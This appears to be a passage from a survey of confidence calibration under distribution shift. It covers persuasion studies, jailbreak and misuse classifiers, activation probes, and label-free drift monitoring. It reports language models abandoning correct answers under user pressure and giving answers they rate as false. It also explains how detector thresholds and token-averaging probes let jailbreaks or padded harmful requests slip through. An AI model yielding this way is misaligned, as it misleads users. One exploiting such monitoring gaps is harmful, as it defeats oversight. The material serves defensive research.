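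Hathidara (October 2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train an agent to forecast its own success more accurately. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and stated its confidence at each step. Training scored each of these confidence levels against the task's final outcome. Across four versions of the method, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%.

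Most of that improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps were in successful attempts. An agent that said 5.7% at every step would have an ECE of almost zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better than this constant prediction.

Training did make the agent's confidence more informative in the first three steps. Of the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training. The agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail, but it got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, TextWorld, it did improve at this in the opening steps. An operator could use such an agent's forecasts to send hard tasks elsewhere, but not yet to decide whether to stop an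 attempt under way.

### What persuasion does to confidence

A model that is well calibrated on its first answer can become badly calibrated after the user replies. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (April 2026) asked three models trivia and science questions, then argued against each answer. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) at each turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE based on token probabilities rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on the three datasets.

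The stated number suffered too. The table shows its ECE before and after the message.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% → 42% | 15% → 32% | 42% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% → 58% | 20% → 35% | 34% → 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26% → 31% | 15% → 20% | 48% → 47% |

Gemma was the most stable, though on Natural Questions it started out so badly calibrated that it had little room to get worse.

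Llama became more overconfident after the message because it often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one without lowering its confidence enough. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. An operator who took rising confidence as a good sign would have been misled in those cases.

The models were small, and the arguments were ordinary ones drawn at random from a prepared set. The attackers who fooled image classifiers searched for the most damaging input, and someone who searched for the most damaging words could probably do more harm than these arguments did.

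To improve calibration, Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network that uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the current answer is right. They trained it on labelled conversations, with the actual accuracy of similar answers at the same turn as the target. For Llama on TriviaQA, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) after persuasion from 26% to 2%, and it kept the ECE below 10% for all three models. The method requires access to the model's internals. It also requires examples of the persuasion it will face, so a new style of argument could be another distribution shift.

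### Confidence without disagreement

A model's stated confidence can drift even when the user never objects. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 by following each answer with four neutral requests, such as asking for more detail. Claude's confidence fell by 3 points on average, mostly on open-ended questions, where it went from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2's rose by less than 1 point and Gemini's hardly changed. On factual questions, confidence stayed almost constant for all three models.

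The paper also reports large changes in calibration error, including a rise from 0.36 to 0.63 for GPT-5.2, but I would not rely on them. Each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, and a third of those were open-ended with no single correct answer, so it isn't clear what accuracy means for them. Gemini's error also fell from 0.33 to nearly zero even in the control group, where the models answered the same question five times in separate conversations. A model remembers nothing between separate conversations, so the fall must come from chance or from the way the study measured the error.

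What is left is weak evidence that neutral follow-up questions do little to the confidence of large models on factual questions.

### Disagreement and the answer a user supplies

A message such as "No, it was Edward Hopper" both rejects the model's answer and supplies another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, October 2026) separated these effects by having users re-ask the question, agree, object without offering an alternative, or name an answer that was either correct or plausible but wrong.

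Almost all of the effect of a user's reply came from the answer it supplied. When users named the correct answer, the models fixed at least four times as many errors as when users re-asked the question or agreed. Naming a wrong answer turned many correct answers into errors. When users objected without offering an alternative, the models dropped some correct answers but rarely corrected wrong ones, so asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check a chatbot.

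Some errors were persistent. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it did not correct when the question was repeated once. Repeating the question several more times fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Offering the option to abstain also fixed none, although the model abstained on 94% of these questions. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had been answering correctly, so its abstentions were not very selective. Naming the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

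After the same user message, the expected calibration error (ECE) could fall for the model's stated confidence, rise for its token probabilities and stay the same for the probability it assigned to "true". Two companies that both advertise calibrated confidence could therefore be using measures that respond quite differently when a user pushes back.

### Updating and yielding

A model that never changed its answer would be no better than one that gives in to pressure, since users are sometimes right. A change is justified when the user's message contains enough evidence for it.

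Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and a rival answer 0.1. The user names the rival. If users name that answer 45% of the time when it is correct and 5% of the time when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives it a new probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.45}{0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.5.$$

The probability that the model's original answer is correct falls to 44%, so the model should switch, but with only 50% confidence in the new answer. If it had switched and claimed 90%, it would have been overconfident, even though the switch was reasonable.

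If the user is trying to mislead the model and would name the rival answer whether or not it was correct, the message contains no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.1. Even when the user is honest, repeating the same claim or stating it more forcefully adds little evidence, so a model that shifts its probability further toward the rival answer with each repetition is yielding to pressure.

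How much weight a model should give a user's suggested answer depends on who the user is, which the conversation usually doesn't reveal. A chatbot calibrated on conversations with well-informed, honest users will give too much weight to suggestions from manipulative ones. This is concept shift, because the same conversation now implies a different probability that the suggested answer is right.

Some evidence suggests that models give in to users even when they rate the new answer as false. When a user talked Qwen2.5-7B out of a correct answer in Tran's experiment, the probability it gave to "true" for its own answer fell by an average of 0.85, so it was giving an answer it rated as almost certainly false. An operator with access to that probability could use it to hold back such answers, though Tran measured it for only one small model on one dataset.

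A model that copied whatever the user said would have an equally high repair rate for correct suggestions, so the high rate alone is not evidence of good judgement. To test this fairly, evaluators can give the model equal numbers of correct and incorrect suggestions in the same wording and compare how often it accepts each. If it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 85% of the incorrect ones, it is mostly copying.

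Retrieved evidence can also mislead models. When Tran replaced the user's claim with a retrieved sentence, sentences that contained the correct answer fixed 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while sentences without it fixed at most 16% and could make a model abandon up to 70% of its correct answers. Showing a model only the helpful sentences would avoid most of that harm, but a filter that did not know the answer in advance fixed few errors.

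## How well do the classifiers that screen requests and messages hold up?

A company that can't rely on its chatbot to resist adversarial users can add a screening classifier, a second model that scores each request, message or output for harm. A score above a threshold triggers an action, such as blocking the request or sending it to a reviewer. Spam and phishing filters work the same way. When traffic changes, these classifiers often still rank harmful cases above most harmless ones, but their thresholds can fail badly. For example, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless cases may flag 20% of them.

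### Why the threshold matters so much

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows how many flags are correct at different false-positive rates (the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags).

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
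| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 3% | 900 | 29,970 | 3% |

If a classifier's false-positive rate drifts from 1% to 3%, the number of false flags triples. Catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If about 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, a classifier that caught all of them with a false-positive rate of 1% would still be correct in only 9% of its flags.

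An operator usually sets the threshold by scoring a sample of harmless requests and picking a value that only a chosen share of them exceed. If the share is 1% and the sample has 1,000 requests, the ten highest scores should be above the threshold. This calculation is nearly the same as the one in split conformal prediction, and it needs no harmful examples.

Label shift changes how common harmful requests are, but not what harmless ones look like. It therefore changes the share of flags that are correct without affecting the false-positive rate. A change in the harmless requests themselves can raise that rate.

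### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often use curated prompts to set the threshold at which a classifier flags a prompt. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether those thresholds suit real users. Four of the detectors they tested read a language model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards. A fifth looked only at how unusual the text was. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of curated instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat.

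One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on which of four language models it monitored. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model flagged more than 5% of prompts. Chance can't explain most of this, since a threshold set on 200 prompts should rarely flag more than 9% if the traffic stays the same. MTK also did better with thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat. For MTK and one other detector, part of the cause may be that their reference data included other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low.

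New thresholds based on real users' prompts cut MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate for Llama-2 across twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection rate had depended on thresholds that flagged too many harmless prompts.

For one family of jailbreaks, MTK's detection rate on Llama-2 was only 11%, although its AUROC was 0.94. This is possible because AUROC averages performance over every threshold. If every harmful prompt scored higher than 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch no harmful ones. MTK's scores came close to this pattern, as its detection rate for the family jumped from 11% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

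A 1% limit on false positives was much harder to meet. Under that limit, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. At that detection rate and a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, only 4% of the flagged requests in the million-request example would be jailbreaks.

Adding examples of a missed family can also weaken detection of other families. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with examples from a family it had missed, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut that average from 47.2% to 9.5%.

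### When only the legitimate mail changes

Real users' prompts differ from curated ones in many ways, so an experiment that changes only the harmless cases is useful. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) ran one on phishing emails in *CyberCane*. They used the same collection of phishing throughout and took legitimate mail from three older public sources. They used legitimate mail from one source to train each classifier and set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, then tested it on mail from another. The table shows the false-positive rates for the better of their conventionally trained classifiers and for their own system, CyberCane.

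| Legitimate mail in training | Legitimate mail in use | Conventional classifier | CyberCane |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | Ling-Spam | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| CEAS | SpamAssassin | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SpamAssassin | Ling-Spam | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| SpamAssassin | CEAS | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Ling-Spam | SpamAssassin | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Ling-Spam | CEAS | 58.4% | 16.0% |

How well a classifier handles a change of mail source depends on the direction of the change. Ling-Spam comes from a single academic mailing list, so training on it exposes a classifier to very little of the variety in legitimate mail. CEAS is much more varied, and thresholds set on it worked well for the other two sources.

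In their main test, Hakim and colleagues replaced all the mail, which came from SpamAssassin and older phishing, with a collection from 2025. The conventional classifiers flagged 20% to 23% of the legitimate mail. At those rates, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

The classifiers could still tell phishing from legitimate mail. One had an AUROC of 0.989 on the new mail, and with a threshold chosen on that mail, it would have caught 73.5% of phishing at a 1% false-positive rate. New phishing didn't cause the false alarms. When the researchers kept the source of legitimate mail the same and switched from phishing written by people to phishing written by language models, no method flagged more than 1.2% of legitimate mail.

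CyberCane scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. This should help because one phishing campaign reaches many organisations, while legitimate mail differs from one organisation to the next. On the 2025 mail, it caught 86.4% of phishing and flagged 5.4% of legitimate messages. This is a clear improvement, but the false-positive rate is still more than five times the budget. With a threshold set on Ling-Spam, it flagged 26.9% of legitimate messages.

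A large language model asked to judge each email avoids much of the problem because it isn't trained on the old mail. Llama 3.3 70B, with a fixed cut-off, flagged 0.2% of the legitimate mail and caught 83.7% of the phishing. It took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 seconds for the local version of CyberCane. It would also have to receive the text of every email, which a hospital may not be able to allow.

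Unlabelled mail can sometimes be used to correct a classifier's threshold. Hakim and colleagues assumed that the scores of new mail form two bell-shaped groups, treated the lower group as legitimate, and set the threshold so that 1% of that group would exceed it. Among the older sources, this brought the best conventional classifier's false-positive rate to between 0.2% and 3.4%. On the 2025 mail, conventional classifiers trained with SpamAssassin or CEAS still flagged 5% to 10% of legitimate messages. The method depends on the scores forming two such groups.

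### Giving a score a fixed meaning

Operators often retrain screening classifiers because attacks change quickly. Each retraining can change the scores, so a rule such as "block anything above 0.8" may then block far more or far fewer requests. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, Cisco, July 2026) proposes a scale on which each score corresponds to a fixed false-positive rate.

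After each retraining, the operator scores a large sample of harmless cases and finds what share of them reach each raw score. A conversion then puts the raw scores on this scale:

| Share of harmless cases that score at least this high | Converted score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 |

Between these points, the converted score rises linearly as the logarithm of the rate falls. If 0.3% of harmless cases reach a certain raw score, that score converts to $0.30 + 0.20 \times \log_{10}(1/0.3) \approx 0.40$. A rule that blocks anything above 0.50 should block about one harmless case in 1,000, whichever version of the classifier is running. A converted score of 0.50 does not mean that a case is 50% likely to be harmful, because that also depends on the detection rate and on how common harmful cases are.

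Berlin tested the conversion on credit card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to fit it and 139,315 others to check it. For a target rate of 0.1%, the measured rate was 0.1005%, a relative error of 0.49%. For a target of 0.01%, it was 0.0093%, a relative error of 7.2%.

These errors are smaller than an operator should expect. To estimate a small rate $p$ to within a relative error of $r$ about 95% of the time, Berlin's planning rule requires roughly

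$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

harmless cases. For the 59,706 cases in the test, this gives a margin of about 26% at a rate of 0.1% and 82% at 0.01%. The 0.01% result rests on only 13 flagged transactions. An operator who wants to be within 25% at that rate needs about 640,000 harmless cases.

The test also used one classifier on one random split of the data, so it didn't measure stability across retrainings. Repeating the conversion after each retraining should provide that stability, as long as the harmless sample still matches the traffic. Berlin assumes that harmless traffic changes slowly and acknowledges that the scale fails when that traffic drifts. If an operator used Dolly prompts as the harmless sample, a converted score of 0.50 could correspond to a rate well above 0.1% for real users.

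### Guard models and calibrated risk

Operators sometimes need a probability of harm, for example to weigh the downsides of blocking a request against those of allowing it. Guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, can provide one through the probabilities they assign to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them generally overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. The error also varied widely between benchmarks. Llama-Guard, for example, had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. Temperature scaling improved calibration on responses. For prompts, correcting for the model's general bias towards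 one label worked well and needed no labelled examples.

A guard model with a low ECE on a benchmark can still overestimate the probability of harm in real traffic, where harmful requests are usually much rarer. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, and label shift lowers that share to one in 1,000. Correcting for the shift divides the odds of harm by 999, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of harm of only 0.9%, and a score of 0.999 to 50%.

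A newer approach estimates risk before a response is complete. After a chatbot has written ten tokens, its answer could still turn out safe or unsafe. In *ProbGuard* (August 2026), Huang, Yao and colleagues define the risk at that point as the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. To create training data, they had the chatbot complete each partial answer 16 times and used a judge model to decide which completions were unsafe. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the training target was 0.25.

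ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the probabilities the chatbot gave to its 50 most likely tokens at each step. A chatbot that wrote "Sorry" with probability 0.51 may be much closer to giving an unsafe answer than one that wrote it with probability 0.99, but the text looks the same in both cases.

Across three chatbots and three datasets, ProbGuard had an average Brier score of 0.029 and an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.142 and 0.131 for the best alternative. These are reductions of 79.6% and 71.9%. (The Brier score here compares the prediction with the share of unsafe completions, so a perfect predictor would score 0.)

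The comparison favours ProbGuard because the targets come from the same judge model that supplied its training data, and because most of the alternatives were built for a different task. The judge disagreed with one dataset's labels about 6% of the time. The test prompts were new but came from the same three datasets as the training prompts. Huang and colleagues report no false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, so it is unclear whether ProbGuard would be calibrated for a service where nearly every request is harmless.

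### Probes and long conversations

Running a second language model on every request takes a lot of compute. A probe is a classifier that needs much less because it uses the monitored model's activations, which are the internal numbers that model already computes as it processes each token.

A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores, which fails on long inputs. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags averages above 0. The request alone averages +4, so the probe flags it. If a user attaches 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses the request.

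Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this problem while building probes at Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on much longer inputs as well.

| Classifier | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
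|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using the highest token score | 8% | 0% | 3% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

Using the highest token score prevents harmless text from diluting a harmful request, but a very long prompt creates hundreds of thousands of chances for a false alarm. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a harmful passage still gets a high score.

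Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither approach solved the problem of conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns, even though all the probes had such conversations in their training data. The probe that used the highest score missed only 3% of the harmful conversations but also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security. None of these changes did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

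A probe can also defer uncertain cases to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although these estimates were highly uncertain.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe a probe that monitors Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI, and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, so that it could learn where in a session the harm occurs.

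With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model used as a classifier. However, the same automated process labelled both the training and test data, which probably helped the probe. On isolated requests from an outside benchmark, CyberSecEval, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

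The probe's false-positive rate depended heavily on where the harmless sessions came from, even though the threshold stayed the same.

| Source of harmless sessions | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Real users' coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 0.6% |
| Simulated sessions | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security-testing company | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but the overall spread is too large to be due to chance. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the probe caught 90% of those, about 14% of its flags would be correct on traffic like the coding sessions and less than 0.5% on traffic like Gray Swan's. A company serving both programmers and security testers would probably need a separate threshold for each.

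## How can an operator find out that calibration has failed?

Monitoring of deployed models mostly tracks their inputs, because true labels arrive late or cost money. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that engineers rely on input signals even though these signals correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance.

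Calibration failure is hard to detect partly because monitoring tends to mix three questions: whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has fallen, and whether calibration has failed. Earlier examples show how the answers can differ.

| Case | Inputs changed? | Accuracy fell? | Calibration failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibrated plant app in winter | Yes | Yes, from 70% to 54% | No |
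| Attack on ResNet50's confidence | Barely | No | Yes |
| Shop with a new return policy | No | Yes | Yes |

When most photos are blurry, the plant app's average confidence falls along with its accuracy. Users get worse answers, but the app's probabilities are still correct.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose the shop's customers send the same mix of messages before and after the policy changes. For any test that uses only the messages,

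$$P_{\text{old}}(X) = P_{\text{new}}(X) \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\text{old}}[\text{alarm}] = P_{\text{new}}[\text{alarm}].$$

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the new policy, however many messages it uses. Adding the model's answers, confidence or internal activations doesn't help, because the model computes all of them from the messages.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits this observation to Zliobaite (2010). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore aims to detect only changes that involve the inputs.

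### Comparing recent scores with old ones

For changes that do affect the inputs, a common check compares the model's recent scores with older ones:

1. Save a reference sample of scores from a period when the model worked well.
2. Keep the latest 100 scores in a sliding window, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. For every possible value, compare the share of reference scores at or below it with the share of recent ones. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.25.
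4. Raise the alarm when the statistic passes a threshold.

The threshold has to allow for repeated checking. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 independent checks. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded its highest value in each, and chose a threshold that about 3% of those values exceeded.

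Leong tested a monitor for distribution shift on four classifiers that screen prompts for harm. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source, such as known jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful prompts. Across the four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 tests. To pass, the monitor had to detect the shift and raise no alarm before it or on a matching stream without a shift. It passed 86.8% of the tests, with a mean delay of 39.7 inputs for a window of 100. All 800 shifts eventually set off the monitor, so every failure was a false alarm.

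The delay depended on the classifier. Paraphrased prompts took an average of 28 inputs to detect from DeBERTa's scores and 86 from ShieldGemma's.

These results measure how much the scores changed and don't show whether accuracy fell. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would give them high scores and set off the alarm. The monitor also reacted to variety among harmless prompts. When these came from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

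After an alarm, Leong tried to restore coverage with weighted conformal prediction, which requires importance weights, or density ratios. Leong estimated these by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, which represent each text as 768 to 4,096 numbers. For three of the four safety classifiers, the simple classifier separated the two sets perfectly, so every old prompt got a weight near zero, which a preset minimum raised to 0.1. Because the weights were then equal, the correction did almost nothing. The effective sample size didn't reveal the problem, because equal weights produce its best possible value, 300 out of 300.

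Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the two sets overlap again. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. At 128 dimensions, the estimates collapsed again for both. Leong did not test whether the reduction restores coverage under the other shifts, or measure how large the prediction sets became. In addition, the old cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this was not the pure covariate shift that the weighting assumes.

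### Estimating accuracy without labels

Monitoring accuracy would be more useful than monitoring scores. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for estimating accuracy from confidence. Suppose a model is right on 80% of old labelled cases, and 80% of its answers to them have a confidence above 0.62. If only 65% of its new answers are above 0.62, the method estimates an accuracy of 65%. In the paper's tests, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

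Performance estimates based on a model's confidence are too high when the model is overconfident, especially for rare classes. Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore recalibrate the confidence for each class separately before estimating performance. But they can only recalibrate on old labels. The satellite classifiers stayed confident as clouds made them wrong, so an estimate based on their confidence would have been far too high. Comparing several models' predictions doesn't necessarily help either, since *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong.

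*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states that estimating performance without labels requires extra assumptions about the shift. An operator also can't check calibration by using average confidence as the estimate of accuracy, because the two will always agree.

Nguyen and colleagues found that some shifts hurt tabular models while others are harmless, and in November 2026 they built a detector called CALD to distinguish the two. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a set of old labelled cases while disagreeing with the model's original answers on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict and the loss on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the model can meet both goals and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low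 compared with a series of trials on old data.

CALD was tested on two tabular models, TabPFN and TabICL, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. With the better model for each dataset, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches on six of the seven datasets with harmful shifts and 71% on the other. It left at least 92% of batches unflagged for four of the seven harmless shifts, but flagged at least 92% for two others. The choice of model matters a lot. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, CALD flagged every batch with TabICL but only 19% with TabPFN.

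Accuracy depends on how many new cases fall in regions where the model makes mistakes, and a detector that uses no labels can't identify those regions. Nguyen and colleagues list pure label shift, concept shift, inputs from unknown classes, adversarial inputs and engineering errors as outside CALD's scope.

Engineering errors can look exactly like a change in the population. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the activity counts drop to zero, either people have stopped listening or the software has failed to match users to their listening records. People who have stopped listening are likely to leave, but missing records don't make anyone more likely to leave.

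Of two common estimation methods, importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, while optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recorded features have changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of departures caught.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
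|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

In October 2026 Leest and colleagues proposed estimating a model's current performance using the pipeline's records, such as whether a match succeeded or how old a data snapshot is. Their method reproduces the observed faults in old labelled data, then reweights those data to match the current population using features that the faults did not affect. Running the model on the result gives the estimate. When values were missing from the streaming data, the estimated F1 score was off by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change.

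The method can also estimate what each repair would gain. In one simulated week, a failed match affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little, while correcting a faulty list of payment types would have gained the most. However, all the faults were simulated, and the main tests assumed that the operator had already identified them. The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

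### How large an audit has to be

Labelling a random sample of recent cases avoids assumptions about the shift. Suppose a model used to be wrong 5% of the time, and its operator wants an audit that has an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 8% and only a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of labels is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.842\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92}}{0.08 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 383,$$

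where 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.842 the chance of detection. In practice, the operator could label 400 answers and raise the alarm at 28 or more errors. With only 100 labels and an alarm at 10 or more, the audit would notice the rise just 28% of the time. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 3,100 labels, which helps explain why Priye and colleagues' monitor missed most small concept shifts.

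The same 400 labels provide less information about calibration. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is perfectly calibrated, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the operator sorts the labelled cases into ten bins of 40. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.05. The operator should therefore compare the measured ECE with the ECE expected from a calibrated model on a sample of that size, rather than with zero.

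A second model can help estimate the error rate more precisely from the same number of human labels. Suppose this judge model finds errors in 6% of 10,000 answers. On 400 of them that people also check, the judge finds errors in 5% and the people in 7%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (7% − 5%) = 8%. Because the human labels measure the judge's error, even a poor judge does not bias the estimate. The estimate is less noisy when the judge is good.

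*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction for continuous monitoring, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. In a test on a small language model, the true error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 with a stronger judge, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. In a test on images, the combined method raised the alarm about 160 steps after the error rate passed the limit, compared with 200 steps using true labels alone. A method without labels never raised the alarm.

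### Tests that an operator can check at any time

An operator who repeats a fixed audit every week will eventually get a false alarm. A betting test avoids this. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on every label that the error rate has risen from 5% to 8%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and a right one multiplies it by 0.92/0.95 ≈ 0.968. If the error rate is still 5%, the bet is fair:

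$$0.05 \times 1.6 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.92}{0.95} = 1.$$

Ville's inequality states that the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars in such a game is at most $\alpha$. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were above 5%, a gambler who stopped there would profit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. An operator who raises the alarm at $20 can therefore check the total after every label, for as long as the model runs, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

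If the error rate is 8%, reaching $20 takes about 370 labels on average, roughly the size of the fixed audit. But if the rate has risen only to 6%, this bet tends to lose money. The operator can split the dollar among several bets, but each of five equal bets would start with 20 cents and have to grow a hundredfold to reach $20 alone.

The model's own probabilities can set the odds, which turns the bet into a test of calibration. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) does this for forecasts and shows that it can reveal miscalibration hidden in the pooled data, for example when forecasts are too high in summer and too low in winter. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses betting to test a proposed correction, which is working if the money grows. The flu clinic corrected a score of 0.50 to 0.83, so a bet on a patient with that score would multiply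 the money by 1.66 if the patient has flu and by 0.34 if not.

Betting tests can be slow when the shift comes late. After 1,000 labels at an error rate of 5%, the dollar has typically shrunk to about a tenth of a cent. Detecting a rise to 8% then takes about 1,240 more labels instead of 370. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by adding up the logarithms of the bets and never letting the total fall below zero:

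$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

But the chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator chooses how often to accept one. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, built such a chart for calibration. $W_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under a suspected error to its probability under the model. If the suspected error is that the true odds have doubled, a score of 0.5 should be 0.67, so a "yes" adds 0.29 and a "no" subtracts 0.41. In simulations with one outcome per step, the chart took an average of 37 steps to detect doubled odds and 234 to raise a false alarm.

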